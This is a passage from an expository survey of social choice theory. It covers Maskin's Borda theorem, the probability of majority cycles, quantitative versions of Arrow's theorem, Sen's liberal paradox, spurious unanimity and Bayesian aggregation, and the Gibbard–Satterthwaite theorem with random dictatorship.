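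The first part covers rules that meet unrestricted domain, collective ordering, independence and citizens' sovereignty. Citizens' sovereignty is a weaker form of non-imposition that requires only that for every pair x and y, some profile gives xRy and some profile gives yRx. As with non-imposition, the only rules that meet all four conditions are the null rule and rules with a dictator or an inverse dictator.

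The second part drops citizens' sovereignty as well. There is then a fixed ranking, possibly with ties, that does not depend on anyone's preferences, and society ranks x strictly above y whenever the fixed ranking does. Within any set of three or more alternatives that the fixed ranking ties, the rule must again be null or have a dictator or an inverse dictator. If a tie involves only two alternatives, the rule can rank them by any method.

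For example, the town could always rank its three possible buildings above its two possible roads, copy Ruth's ranking of the buildings and rank the roads by majority vote. This rule produces a ranking for every profile and satisfies independence, but it puts the roads last even if everyone prefers them to the buildings.

The fixed ranking puts x at least as high as y if society does so in at least one profile. Independence makes this relation transitive. If society ranks x at least as high as y in one profile and y at least as high as z in another, there is a third profile that copies everyone's ranking of x and y from the first and of y and z from the second. By independence, both social rankings carry over to the third profile, so society ranks x at least as high as z there.

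Mossel and Tamuz specified exactly what may happen when a dictator is indifferent, which neither Arrow nor Wilson had done. They imagine a company whose chief executive decides whenever she strictly prefers one option to another. If she is indifferent between x and y, a deputy may decide, and if she is indifferent between z and w, the rest of the staff may vote. But if she is indifferent among x, y and z, she cannot leave each pair to a different person, because their decisions might form a cycle.

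Wilson's theorem shows that the Pareto condition contributes little to Arrow's impossibility result. Without it, a group's ranking can ignore its members' preferences or reverse those of one member, but the members still cannot share power over three or more alternatives.

### Maskin's theorem about the Borda count

Relaxing independence achieves much more. The Borda count breaks the original condition because a third candidate's position can affect how two others compare, but it meets Maskin's weaker version, which applies only if each voter also keeps the same number of alternatives between the two. Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this version together with unrestricted domain, anonymity, positive responsiveness and three further conditions:

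- Neutrality: if the alternatives swap names in everyone's ranking, they swap names in the collective ranking too.
- Ranking consistency: if society consists of several groups, and the rule gives each group the same ranking without ties, the alternative at the top of that ranking is also at the top for society as a whole.
- Continuity: a small enough change in the shares of voters with each ranking never overturns a strict collective preference.

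Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship follow from these conditions. The proof assumes a continuum of voters whose rankings have no ties.

A special case shows where Borda's equal steps come from. Suppose a third of the voters have each of the three rankings in the Condorcet cycle, ABC, BCA and CAB. If society ranked A above B, then by neutrality and anonymity it would also have to rank B above C and C above A. That is a cycle, so A and B must tie.

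In this tie, two-thirds of the voters rank A immediately above B, while one-third rank B above A with C in between. Maskin's version of independence implies that A and B tie whenever a third of the voters have the ranking BCA, however the others divide between ABC and CAB. Positive responsiveness then implies that A beats B if the share with BCA is smaller than a third, and B beats A if it is larger. One voter who ranks B two places above A therefore counts as much as two voters who rank A one place above B, as in the Borda count.

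Each condition is necessary. For instance, weighted Borda counts break only anonymity, and a rule that always declares a tie breaks only positive responsiveness. Gabriel Gendler devised a rule for three alternatives that breaks only ranking consistency. If 39% of voters rank the buildings ACB, 41% put B immediately above A and 20% rank them BCA, the Borda count puts B narrowly ahead of A, and Gendler's rule puts A ahead of B. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024), Gendler constructs other rules for three alternatives that differ much more from Borda's.

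The case for the Borda count is stronger with more alternatives. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that with four or more candidates and finitely many voters, the only rules that satisfy Maskin's version of independence, unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality are the Borda count, its reverse and the rule that always declares a tie. Weak Pareto excludes the last two. This largely answers Maskin's question about whether his theorem needs a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, give another answer, using an axiom that limits how sensitive the rule can be to small changes in preferences.

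These results still depend on accepting Maskin's version of independence. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken Arrow's condition differently, and their version, together with five other axioms, singles out Split Cycle instead. So the theorems do not by themselves settle the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet, which now depends on which information about third alternatives a rule should use.

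Counting the alternatives between two others also makes the result depend on which alternatives are on the list. Suppose three residents prefer the gallery (A) to the bathhouse (B) and two prefer the bathhouse, so the gallery wins. Someone then proposes a second bathhouse (C) that everyone considers slightly worse than the first. The rankings become three ABC and two BCA. With two points for each first place and one for each second, the first bathhouse now beats the gallery by 7 points to 6.

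Maskin argues that his condition prevents spoilers, by which he means candidates who change the result when some voters move them from the bottom of their ballots to the top. His definition does not cover the second bathhouse, C, because it is never anyone's first choice. His inference about strength of preference can also go wrong. Two residents rank C between B and A because it resembles B, so its position is little evidence of how strongly they prefer B to A.

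Maskin acknowledges that anonymity and neutrality do not suit every decision. Shareholders may have votes in proportion to their stakes, and an assembly may want to favour the status quo. Nobody has yet worked out all the rules that remain if both conditions are dropped.

### How often majorities cycle

A town might keep majority voting and accept an occasional cycle. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on how often cycles occur. If three voters each pick at random from the six possible rankings of three options, without ties, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. Mossel (2020) derives the limit for a large odd number of voters in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, a calculation that goes back to Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1952.

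We can record the majority vote on A against B as +1 if A wins and −1 if B wins, and do the same for B against C and C against A. A cycle occurs when the three numbers are equal. If E is the expected product of two of these numbers, averaged over the three pairs, the probability of a cycle is ¼(1 + 3E).

For a single voter, the product of two such numbers is +1 for two of the six rankings and −1 for the other four, so it averages −1/3. For the majority in a very large electorate, the average product is about −0.216. The chance of a cycle is therefore

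1 − 3 arccos(−1/3) / 2π ≈ 0.088,

or about 8.8%. Adding more voters does not make cycles disappear.

This figure applies to an electorate with no shared opinions, so it is not a forecast for real elections. Mossel notes that cycles seem more likely when voters have no bias towards any candidate.

A rule is balanced if each alternative in a pair has a 50% chance of winning when voters choose their rankings at random. Among balanced rules that satisfy independence and give no single voter much influence, majority voting makes cycles least likely. According to *On the probability of a rational outcome for generalized social welfare functions*, a balanced rule for three alternatives produces a cycle at most a quarter of the time if more support for an alternative never hurts it.

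### Rules that almost never cycle

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a non-dictatorial rule satisfying weak Pareto and independence will produce a cycle for at least one profile. With ten voters and three alternatives, that could mean one profile in 60 million. If rules that cycled this rarely existed for large electorates, the theorem would hardly matter in practice.

Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, gave the first general reason to doubt it. He split a rule for comparing two alternatives into parts that depend on single voters, on pairs of voters, on triples and so on. The weights of these parts, W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on, add up to 1 for a balanced rule. If a rule treats all three alternatives alike, the chance of a cycle is

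¼(1 − W₁ + W₂/3 − W₃/9 + …).

The chance of a cycle is zero only if W₁, the weight on single voters, is 1. A rule that always picks one of two alternatives and has all its weight on single voters must copy or reverse one voter. If cycles are rare, most of the weight must still be on single voters. For example, a 1% chance of a cycle requires W₁ to be at least 95.5%. Kalai concluded that a balanced rule for three alternatives that rarely cycles must give nearly the same results as a dictatorship, possibly a reversed one.

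The restriction to balanced rules matters because a rule that almost always puts the gallery first will rarely cycle, but it need not resemble a dictatorship. In *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, Mossel (2009; final version 2012) dealt with such rules by comparing each one with all the rules that satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and never cycle. If ties are not allowed, the rules that never cycle in this way divide the alternatives into groups and rank the groups in a fixed order. Within each group of three or more, they follow or reverse one voter's ranking. Within a group of two, they can use any method that depends on the voters.

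Sharing power leads to cycles. Suppose Ruth can change the collective ranking of A and B when the other voters hold certain opinions on that pair, and Omar can do the same for B and C.

1. Fix the opinions that give Ruth and Omar this power. Ruth's view on A against B and Omar's view on B against C remain open.
2. Choose everyone's view on C against A so that their own ranking cannot cycle. For Ruth, this view must break the cycle whatever she thinks of A and B. For Omar, it must do so whatever he thinks of B and C.
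3. By independence, the collective ranking of C and A is now settled. Ruth and Omar can each still choose the view that completes a cycle.

Mossel gave a probabilistic version of this result. If both voters have such power often enough, the probability of a cycle does not shrink as the electorate grows. Separate arguments cover the cases where no voter, or only one, has much influence.

In the table, distance is the share of profiles for which two rules give different results. C and K are constants that do not depend on the number of voters, and k is the number of alternatives. All three results assume that the rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and that each voter independently chooses a ranking without ties, uniformly at random.

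| Result | Rules covered | If the chance of a cycle is below | The rule lies within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai | Balanced, three alternatives | ε | Kε of a dictatorship |
| Mossel | Any, k ≥ 3 | exp(−C/ε²¹) | k²ε of an exact exception |
| Keller | Any, k ≥ 3 | C(ε/k²)³ | ε of an exact exception |

Mossel's bound is extremely weak. For ε = 0.1, the theorem applies only when the chance of a cycle is below exp(−C × 10²¹). Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, replaced this with a bound of Cε³, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. The bound cannot be as simple as Kalai's. Suppose a rule always puts A above B, and puts A above C and C above B unless an overwhelming majority disagrees. If each of these two exceptions has probability ε, the rule is about ε away from any rule that never produces a cycle. But a cycle requires both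 exceptions at once, which has a probability of only about ε³. Keller's constant C is still very small, so the theorem gives little practical guidance about how much power a rule must concentrate to keep cycles below, say, 1%.

A town could instead require a transitive ranking every time and accept occasional violations of independence. Mossel and Tamuz report that such a rule faces a similar limit. If it satisfies independence for a large enough share of profiles, it must agree with a dictatorial rule on most profiles.

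Mossel's theorem holds even if some rankings are more likely than others, as long as each ranking is as likely as its reverse and has some chance of occurring. Single-peaked preferences fail the second condition because nobody ranks the middle alternative last. The theorem therefore does not contradict Black's result that majority voting never produces a cycle when an odd number of voters have such preferences.

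## When unanimity misleads: rights and beliefs, from 1970 on

Almost everyone who tried to escape Arrow's theorem kept the Pareto condition, and Wilson's theorem shows that they would have gained little by dropping it. But there may be reasons to drop it that have nothing to do with Arrow's theorem. People can agree unanimously about something that is none of their business, or agree on a choice only because they disagree about the facts.

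### Sen's liberal paradox

Whether you sleep on your back or on your belly should be up to you, even if most of your neighbours have a preference about it. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, formalized this idea as a very weak condition, now called minimal liberalism. It requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of alternatives that society always ranks according to their strict preference, whichever of the two they prefer. The two alternatives in a pair should differ only in that person's private affairs.

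Sen proved that any rule meeting unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and minimal liberalism produces a cycle for some profile. His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd likes the idea of Prude having to read it.

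- Lewd controls the choice between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He wants to read it, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
- Prude has the same right over his own reading, so society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
- Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by weak Pareto society does too.

These three rankings form a cycle. Whichever outcome society picks, it overrides either somebody's right or a unanimous preference.

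The general proof works the same way. Suppose Ruth and Omar each control a pair of alternatives. If they control the same pair, a contradiction arises when they disagree about it. If the pairs share one alternative, say Ruth controls x and y while Omar controls x and z, let Ruth's ranking be xyz and Omar's yzx, and let everyone else prefer y to z. Society then ranks x above y because of Ruth, y above z because everyone does, and z above x because of Omar, which is a cycle. If the pairs share no alternative, say Ruth controls x and y while Omar controls z and w, let Ruth's ranking be wxyz and Omar's yzwx, and let everyone else prefer w to x and y to z. Society then ranks w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w, which is again a cycle.

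Each case uses only one profile, so the proof doesn't need independence, and replacing that condition with Maskin's weaker one doesn't avoid the result. The collective ranking must be free of cycles but need not be transitive. Sen's minimal liberalism is stronger than Arrow's non-dictatorship, because a dictator would prevail even on the pairs that other people are supposed to control. Minimal liberalism in effect requires different dictators on different pairs, which Arrow's conditions already ruled out.

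Sen was criticizing welfarism, which Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, define as judging social policies only by their effects on people's utilities. The Pareto condition is a mild form of welfarism, since it applies only when everyone agrees, but it still ignores what the preferences are about. If Prude and Lewd ranked a gallery, a bathhouse and a clinic in the same way they ranked the three outcomes for the book, neither would have a special claim over any pair, and following their unanimous preference would seem harmless. A rule that uses only rankings cannot distinguish that case from the one about the book.

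### Can people trade their rights?

The economists Hillinger and Lapham objected in 1971 that liberalism gives no general protection to choices that affect other people's welfare. Prude's and Lewd's choices affect each other's welfare because each minds what the other reads. In a 1971 reply, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen pointed out that liberalism would then protect only actions to which nobody objects. He called this an "empty box" that would not address privacy or minority rights and would add nothing to the Pareto condition.

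Julian Blau, who had found the mistake in Arrow's proof, showed in 1975 that the paradox arises only if people have nosy preferences, which an unrestricted domain allows. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book and Prude wouldn't mind.

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people can waive their rights. Prude is entitled to have "nobody reads" ranked above "Prude reads". But if he exercises this right, Lewd's right takes society from "nobody reads" to "Lewd reads", which Prude likes least. On Gibbard's account, Prude therefore waives his right, the cycle disappears, and Prude reads the book. The two could reach the same result by contract, with Prude promising to read the book if Lewd does not read it. Sen later objected that Prude might not want such a contract, especially if he thinks people should mind their own business. Enforcing it would also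 be unpleasant, because somebody would have to check that Prude was reading.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights limit what is open to collective choice and do not belong in a collective ranking. People first exercise their rights, and society then chooses among the possibilities that remain. Once Prude declines the book and Lewd takes it, society has nothing left to decide. The economist M. J. Farrell formalized a similar idea in 1976. He grouped together states that differ only in a private matter and let society choose between groups but not within them. "Nobody reads" differs from each of the other two outcomes only in a private matter, so all three form a single group and society has no choice to make.

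*On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) quotes Farrell's admission that the size of the groups was itself a major political issue. Both approaches also leave Lewd with the book, although he and Prude would both rather Prude had it. The approaches protect rights by no longer requiring an efficient outcome.

### Rights as permitted actions

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argued that Sen's definition often conflicts with our ordinary idea of a right. Suppose Ruth and Omar each put on a red or a blue shirt without seeing the other's. Ruth wants the colours to match, and Omar wants them to differ. Each controls every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own shirt, an extension that Pattanaik and Xu consider consistent with Sen's intention. If the shirts match, Omar prefers the outcome in which only his own shirt is different, so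 the match violates his right. If the shirts differ, the outcome violates Ruth's right for the same reason. Every outcome therefore violates somebody's right, even though both chose their own shirts and nobody interfered.

The alternative is to describe rights with a game form, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions. Omar's right to choose his shirt means that he may wear either one, whatever his preferences. He has no right to any particular combination of colours.

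Sen replied in 1992 that "we must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'". Society still has to decide which actions to permit, and he thought the connection with his own approach would reappear in the reasons for that decision. This seems right for smoking in a shared room, where nobody can say whether lighting a cigarette is permitted without considering what it does to the others, but it is less convincing for choosing one's own shirt.

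Game forms do not guarantee efficient outcomes either. In an example that goes back to Gibbard, two neighbours are painting their houses. Ruth likes blue and hates red, while Omar likes green and hates yellow, but each cares even more about making the other live with a hated colour. Whatever the other does, Ruth is better off painting her house blue and Omar is better off painting his green. Yet both would prefer Ruth's house to be red and Omar's yellow. In *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) worked out which game forms allow such conflicts under different assumptions about how people play. A version of the paradox also affects the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, according to *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*.

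Sen's own solution, from 1976, limits the Pareto condition. It relies on a liberal individual, who asks society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with other people's preferences about their own protected affairs. If Lewd is such a person, he accepts that "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". He also wants "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". Together these rankings put "Lewd reads" above "Prude reads", so he withdraws his opposite preference, and the Pareto condition no longer applies to that pair. Lewd gets the book, whereas Gibbard's solution gives it to Prude. One liberal is enough to break this cycle, but it remains if neither man will withdraw a preference.

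### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A unanimous preference can also be a poor guide when it rests on conflicting beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back out. For each man, winning has a utility of 1, losing −5 and not fighting 0. Each believes he has an 85% chance of winning, so his expected utility from fighting is

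0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10.

Both therefore prefer the duel, so weak Pareto requires society to prefer it too. But if the first man's chance of winning is p, his expected utility is 6p − 5 and his opponent's is 1 − 6p, which add up to −4 whatever p is. The duel is good for the first man only if p is above 5/6 and for the second only if p is below 1/6, so no single probability makes it good for both.

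Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay he wrote in 1997, calls this kind of agreement spurious. In his main example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-modernising neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. The rest value the old way of life and expect the bridge only to make things a little more convenient. Mongin argues that an observer needs reasons for preferring the bridge, and that people's preferences alone don't supply any. The observer can draw only on the people's own reasons, which conflict. The agreement therefore gives no reason to build the bridge, though building it could still be right.

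Such cases are easy to produce. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, Omar thinks 20%, and both want the same prize. Under one bet, Ruth wins if it rains, or if it stays dry and a fair die shows 1 or 2. Otherwise, Omar wins. Each estimates their own chance of winning at about 53%, so both prefer this bet to the one with the winning conditions swapped. Mongin shows that if events can be divided finely enough, any difference in probabilities, together with opposite preferences over some pair of outcomes, creates infinitely many spurious agreements.

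Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but both think the bridge is worth building. Mongin thinks this agreement carries no weight either. The extension is harder to accept, because it would also count against many ordinary compromises. People who like different parts of a compromise need not be mistaken about anything, unlike the duellists, who cannot both be right about who is likely to win.

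### Why society cannot simply form its own beliefs

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices under uncertainty meet certain axioms acts as if they maximised expected utility, using their own probabilities for events and utilities for outcomes. A group might try to do the same by deriving its beliefs only from its members' probabilities and its values only from their utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that if such a method respects unanimous beliefs and always leads to Pareto optimal decisions, then one person's beliefs must always be the group's beliefs.

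Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion for a single profile. The two-person case shows why. Choose the utility scales so that some outcome is worth 0 to everyone, and consider a prospect that yields x if event E happens and that outcome otherwise. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto condition makes society's value for the prospect a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities. But if society has a probability P₀ of its own, its value must also equal P₀(E) times its utility for x. So for every x,

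a₁P₁(E)U₁(x) + a₂P₂(E)U₂(x) = P₀(E)[a₁U₁(x) + a₂U₂(x)].

If Ruth's and Omar's utilities vary independently, the terms have to match one by one. Society's probability must equal Ruth's unless her weight a₁ is zero, and Omar's unless a₂ is zero. When their beliefs differ, one of the weights must be zero. Weak Pareto allows a zero weight, and the other person's beliefs and tastes then become society's. No solution exists under strong Pareto, which requires both weights to be positive.

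The independence of the utilities matters because if Ruth and Omar had the same tastes, society could average their beliefs. If they had the same beliefs, it could add up their utilities, as Harsanyi did. With more people, Mongin's theorem assumes that nobody's beliefs or tastes are a weighted combination of the others'.

According to Mongin, most writers would rather give up the Pareto condition here than let society's preferences violate Savage's axioms. Gilboa and colleagues found that they could keep part of the condition by applying it only to prospects for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such prospects, society must be indifferent too. This restricted condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probability is a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with probability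 weights that sum to 1.

The result about beliefs is surprising, because the condition never applies where people disagree about probabilities. The proof starts with an event E that everyone thinks has a 50% chance. Each person is indifferent between a prospect that yields x if E happens and y if not, and one that yields the reverse. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give E a 50% chance, unless it is indifferent between x and y. The rest of the proof extends this to all other probabilities, using the fact that events can be divided finely.

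With equal weights on the duellists' utilities, society values the duel at −4 whoever wins, so it prefers no duel whatever probability it uses. The theorem also allows other weights, including negative ones and those that create a dictator. Ruling out negative weights and dictators requires further conditions.

Even agreed probabilities can mislead. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white, and Ruth and Omar each draw one, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If both drew white, each says 10%, because the total is even only if the other also drew white. An observer who hears both answers can infer that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even. But any weighted average of the two answers is 10%.

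Mongin used a version of this example against his own first attempt at a restricted Pareto condition. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same difficulty for the condition that Gilboa and colleagues propose. That condition can contradict what everyone would prefer after pooling their information. The paper adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would also know enough to pool the information for them.

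### Letting the weights move

One can also keep the full Pareto condition and stop requiring society to have a single set of beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers an agent, such as a company or a robot, that acts for several people, called principals. The principals choose the agent's policy in advance, and each judges it by their own beliefs.

In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the agent gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, whereas splitting the cake gives each only 20. An agent with fixed weights can't achieve 27 for both, because it always splits the cake if Alice's share of the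 total weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

A Pareto-optimal agent must instead choose, at each step, the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations | actions) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations | actions) · E₂[U₂].

w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁(observations | actions) is the probability that the first principal's initial beliefs assigned to the agent's observations so far, given the actions it took. E₁[U₁] is that principal's expected utility from here on, under their own beliefs updated on those observations. A red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. If the starting weights are equal, then leaving out the common factor of one half, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3.

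Small differences in probability add up over many observations. If one principal assigns a probability of 60% to each of ten successive observations and the other assigns 50%, the first principal's weight relative to the other's grows about sixfold.

The proof assumes that the agent remembers everything and can choose between policies at random. Random choice makes the set of possible pairs of expected utilities convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two. An agent would maximise the same sum if it thought a weighted coin toss had decided both whose beliefs were true and whose utility counted. As such an agent learns more, Bayes' rule shifts its weights towards whoever predicted better.

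The shift comes from the assumption that the principals start with different beliefs and that each judges the policy by their own. If they share beliefs, the probability factors are equal and cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still do not want to revise their own. This excludes the urn example, where Ruth and Omar would change their minds once they heard each other's answers.

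Under the formula with equal weights, the duel scores 0.10 + 0.10 against 0 for not fighting, so the agent would arrange it. Anyone who accepts Mongin's criticism of spurious unanimity will therefore reject the theorem's premise. The formula can also concentrate power over time. If one of two principals gave zero probability to something that then happens, that principal's weight falls to zero and the agent serves only the other. Critch and Russell suggest that making the implicit bets explicit could help people negotiate better contracts, provided that the losers still honour the contracts after the bets are settled.

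## Strategic voting, random dictatorship and lotteries, from 1973 on

The rules discussed so far start from people's true preferences. But a town sees only ballots, and a voter can sometimes get a better result by casting a false one. In the earlier Borda election with five voters, the two whose true ranking was BAC could get B elected by ranking C above A. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, gives several reasons to worry about this. A voting rule's attractive properties assume honest ballots, so they may fail once voters lie. Working out the best lie also takes time and information about the other voters, and some people have much more of both than others.

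### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A social choice function is strategy-proof if no voter can get an alternative they prefer by submitting a false ranking, whatever rankings the others submit. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that no serious voting rule has this property. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved their conjecture, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. Their theorem is that any strategy-proof social choice function with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, one fixed voter who always gets their favourite among those outcomes.

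Majority voting between two buildings is an exception to the theorem, because a false vote can only help the building the voter likes less. Restricting preferences can also remove the incentive to vote falsely. If the residents have single-peaked preferences over the clinic's budget, the town can choose the median favourite. With favourites of $1 million, $2 million and $4 million, it spends $2 million. Ruth, whose favourite is $1 million, can change the result only by claiming a favourite above $2 million, which raises it. If the town used the average instead, about $2.33 million, she could lower it to $2 million by claiming a favourite of zero.

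Replacing rankings with grades does not prevent strategic voting. Gibbard proved his result for game forms, which include any procedure where the outcome depends on the actions people choose. Unless the procedure has a dictator or at most two outcomes, some voter can have preferences for which no action is best regardless of what the others do. A town that grades its buildings can avoid Arrow's theorem, but its residents may still have to guess how others will vote.

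### A proof through monotonicity

A social choice function is monotonic if the winner still wins whenever voters change their rankings without moving any alternative from below the winner to above it. Muller and Satterthwaite (1977), in *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness*, proved that monotonicity and strategy-proofness are equivalent if voters can submit any ranking without ties.

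If a strategy-proof rule picks the gallery, it still does so after Ruth changes her ranking, provided she moves nothing from below the gallery to above it. Suppose the bathhouse won instead. If her old ranking put the bathhouse above the gallery, she could have gained by submitting the new one. If her old ranking put the gallery above the bathhouse, so does the new one, and someone with the new ranking could gain by submitting the old one. Either case contradicts strategy-proofness. When several people change their rankings, the same argument applies to each in turn.

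Conversely, suppose the rule is monotonic, and Ruth gets the gallery if she ranks honestly but the bathhouse, which she likes better, if she lies. Now suppose she instead submits a ranking with the bathhouse first and the gallery second. Compared with the lie, this ranking puts nothing new above the bathhouse, so the bathhouse must win. But it also puts nothing new above the gallery compared with her honest ranking, where the bathhouse was already higher. The gallery must therefore win too, which is impossible.

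If every alternative can win, monotonicity also makes the rule respect unanimity. If A wins in some profile, it still wins after moving to the top of everyone's ranking, and the order of the other alternatives then doesn't matter. So we don't need to assume the Pareto condition separately here, just as Arrow didn't in 1951.

We still have to find the dictator. Let Ruth, Omar and Lena all rank the buildings ACB, so that A wins. Then, one at a time, they move B to the top of their rankings until B wins. Suppose the winner changes when Omar moves B past A.

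| Profile | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BAC | ABC | ACB | A | Omar has not yet moved B past A |
| 2 | BAC | BAC | ACB | B | Omar has moved B past A |
| 3 | BCA | BAC | CAB | B | B has not fallen since profile 2 |
| 4 | BCA | ABC | CAB | A | If B won here, it would also win in profile 1; if C won, it would also win in profile 3 |
| 5 | CBA | ACB | CAB | A | A has not fallen since profile 4 |
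| 6 | CBA | ACB | CBA | A | If C won here, it would also win in profile 5; B cannot win because everyone prefers C |

If B won in profile 6, it would still win after everyone moved C to the top, which would violate unanimity. So A wins, even though only Omar ranks it first and the other two rank it last. By monotonicity, A wins whenever Omar ranks it first. The same argument shows that someone has this power over B and someone has it over C. Both must be Omar, since otherwise two people could rank different buildings first and both buildings would have to win.

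This proof is the three-person case of one that Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives for any number of people. Reny prints that proof side by side with a proof of Arrow's theorem, and both use the same profiles in the same order. Where an alternative wins in the first proof, it tops the collective ranking in the Arrow proof, which uses independence instead of monotonicity. Reny concludes that the logical underpinnings of the two theorems are identical. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's with a computer-checked proof. Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò, in *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root*, derive both theorems from a single principle.

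The connection strengthens the case for independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under Maskin's weaker version of the condition, the Borda count is an acceptable way to rank alternatives, but voters may still have reason to misreport their preferences.

### Drawing a ballot from a hat

Most voting rules can produce ties, which a town may break by drawing lots. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) therefore studied rules that turn each profile of strict rankings into a lottery. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, for any utilities that fit their true ranking.

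One example is random dictatorship, in which the town puts all the ballots in a hat, draws one and builds its first choice. A false ballot makes no difference unless the town draws it, and then it can only replace the voter's favourite with a building they like less. Another strategy-proof rule is to draw two buildings at random and decide between them by majority vote. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a mixture of rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or can only choose between two fixed alternatives.

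The Pareto condition removes most of these mixtures. Suppose the town never gives any chance to a building if everyone prefers another. Then a rule restricted to the gallery and the bathhouse cannot be part of the mixture, because it would select one of them even if everyone preferred the clinic to both. A part that depends only on Ruth's ballot must select her favourite. If it ever gave a chance to another building, it would still do so when all the other voters shared her ranking, and everyone would then prefer her favourite to that building. So each part selects one person's favourite. Gibbard credits this corollary, which requires at least three alternatives, to Hugo Sonnenschein. If the rule must also treat voters equally, each has the same chance of deciding.

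Under random dictatorship, nobody is a dictator in Arrow's sense, because nobody's preferences are certain to prevail. But one person decides the outcome of each draw, and the other ballots have no effect. If 999,999 of a million residents rank the clinic last and one ranks it first, the clinic has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen. Lederer cites a result by Jean-Pierre Benoît that every strategy-proof lottery rule sometimes gives a chance to an alternative that all voters but one rank last.

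Non-dictatorship is also a much weaker safeguard when a voting rule can use chance. A town could draw Ruth's ballot with a probability of 99% and share the remaining 1% among everyone else. This rule is strategy-proof, respects unanimity and has no dictator, but it violates anonymity.

Random dictatorship is also bad at finding compromises. Suppose Ruth and Omar are the only residents, with these utilities:

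| | Gallery | Bathhouse | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Omar | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Drawing a ballot gives each voter an expected utility of 0.5. Both would rather have the clinic, which cannot win because it is nobody's favourite. Gibbard used cases like this to show that a strategy-proof rule has an ordinary dictator if it never produces a lottery that everyone would exchange for another. Applying the Pareto condition to expected utilities therefore brings back the dictator that the lottery was meant to remove. Gibbard regarded all the strategy-proof mixtures as "grossly defective" ways of making community decisions.

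*Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) covers rules that draw a set of alternatives instead of a single one. The rules that are strategy-proof and respect unanimity are still random dictatorships, and they only draw sets with one member.

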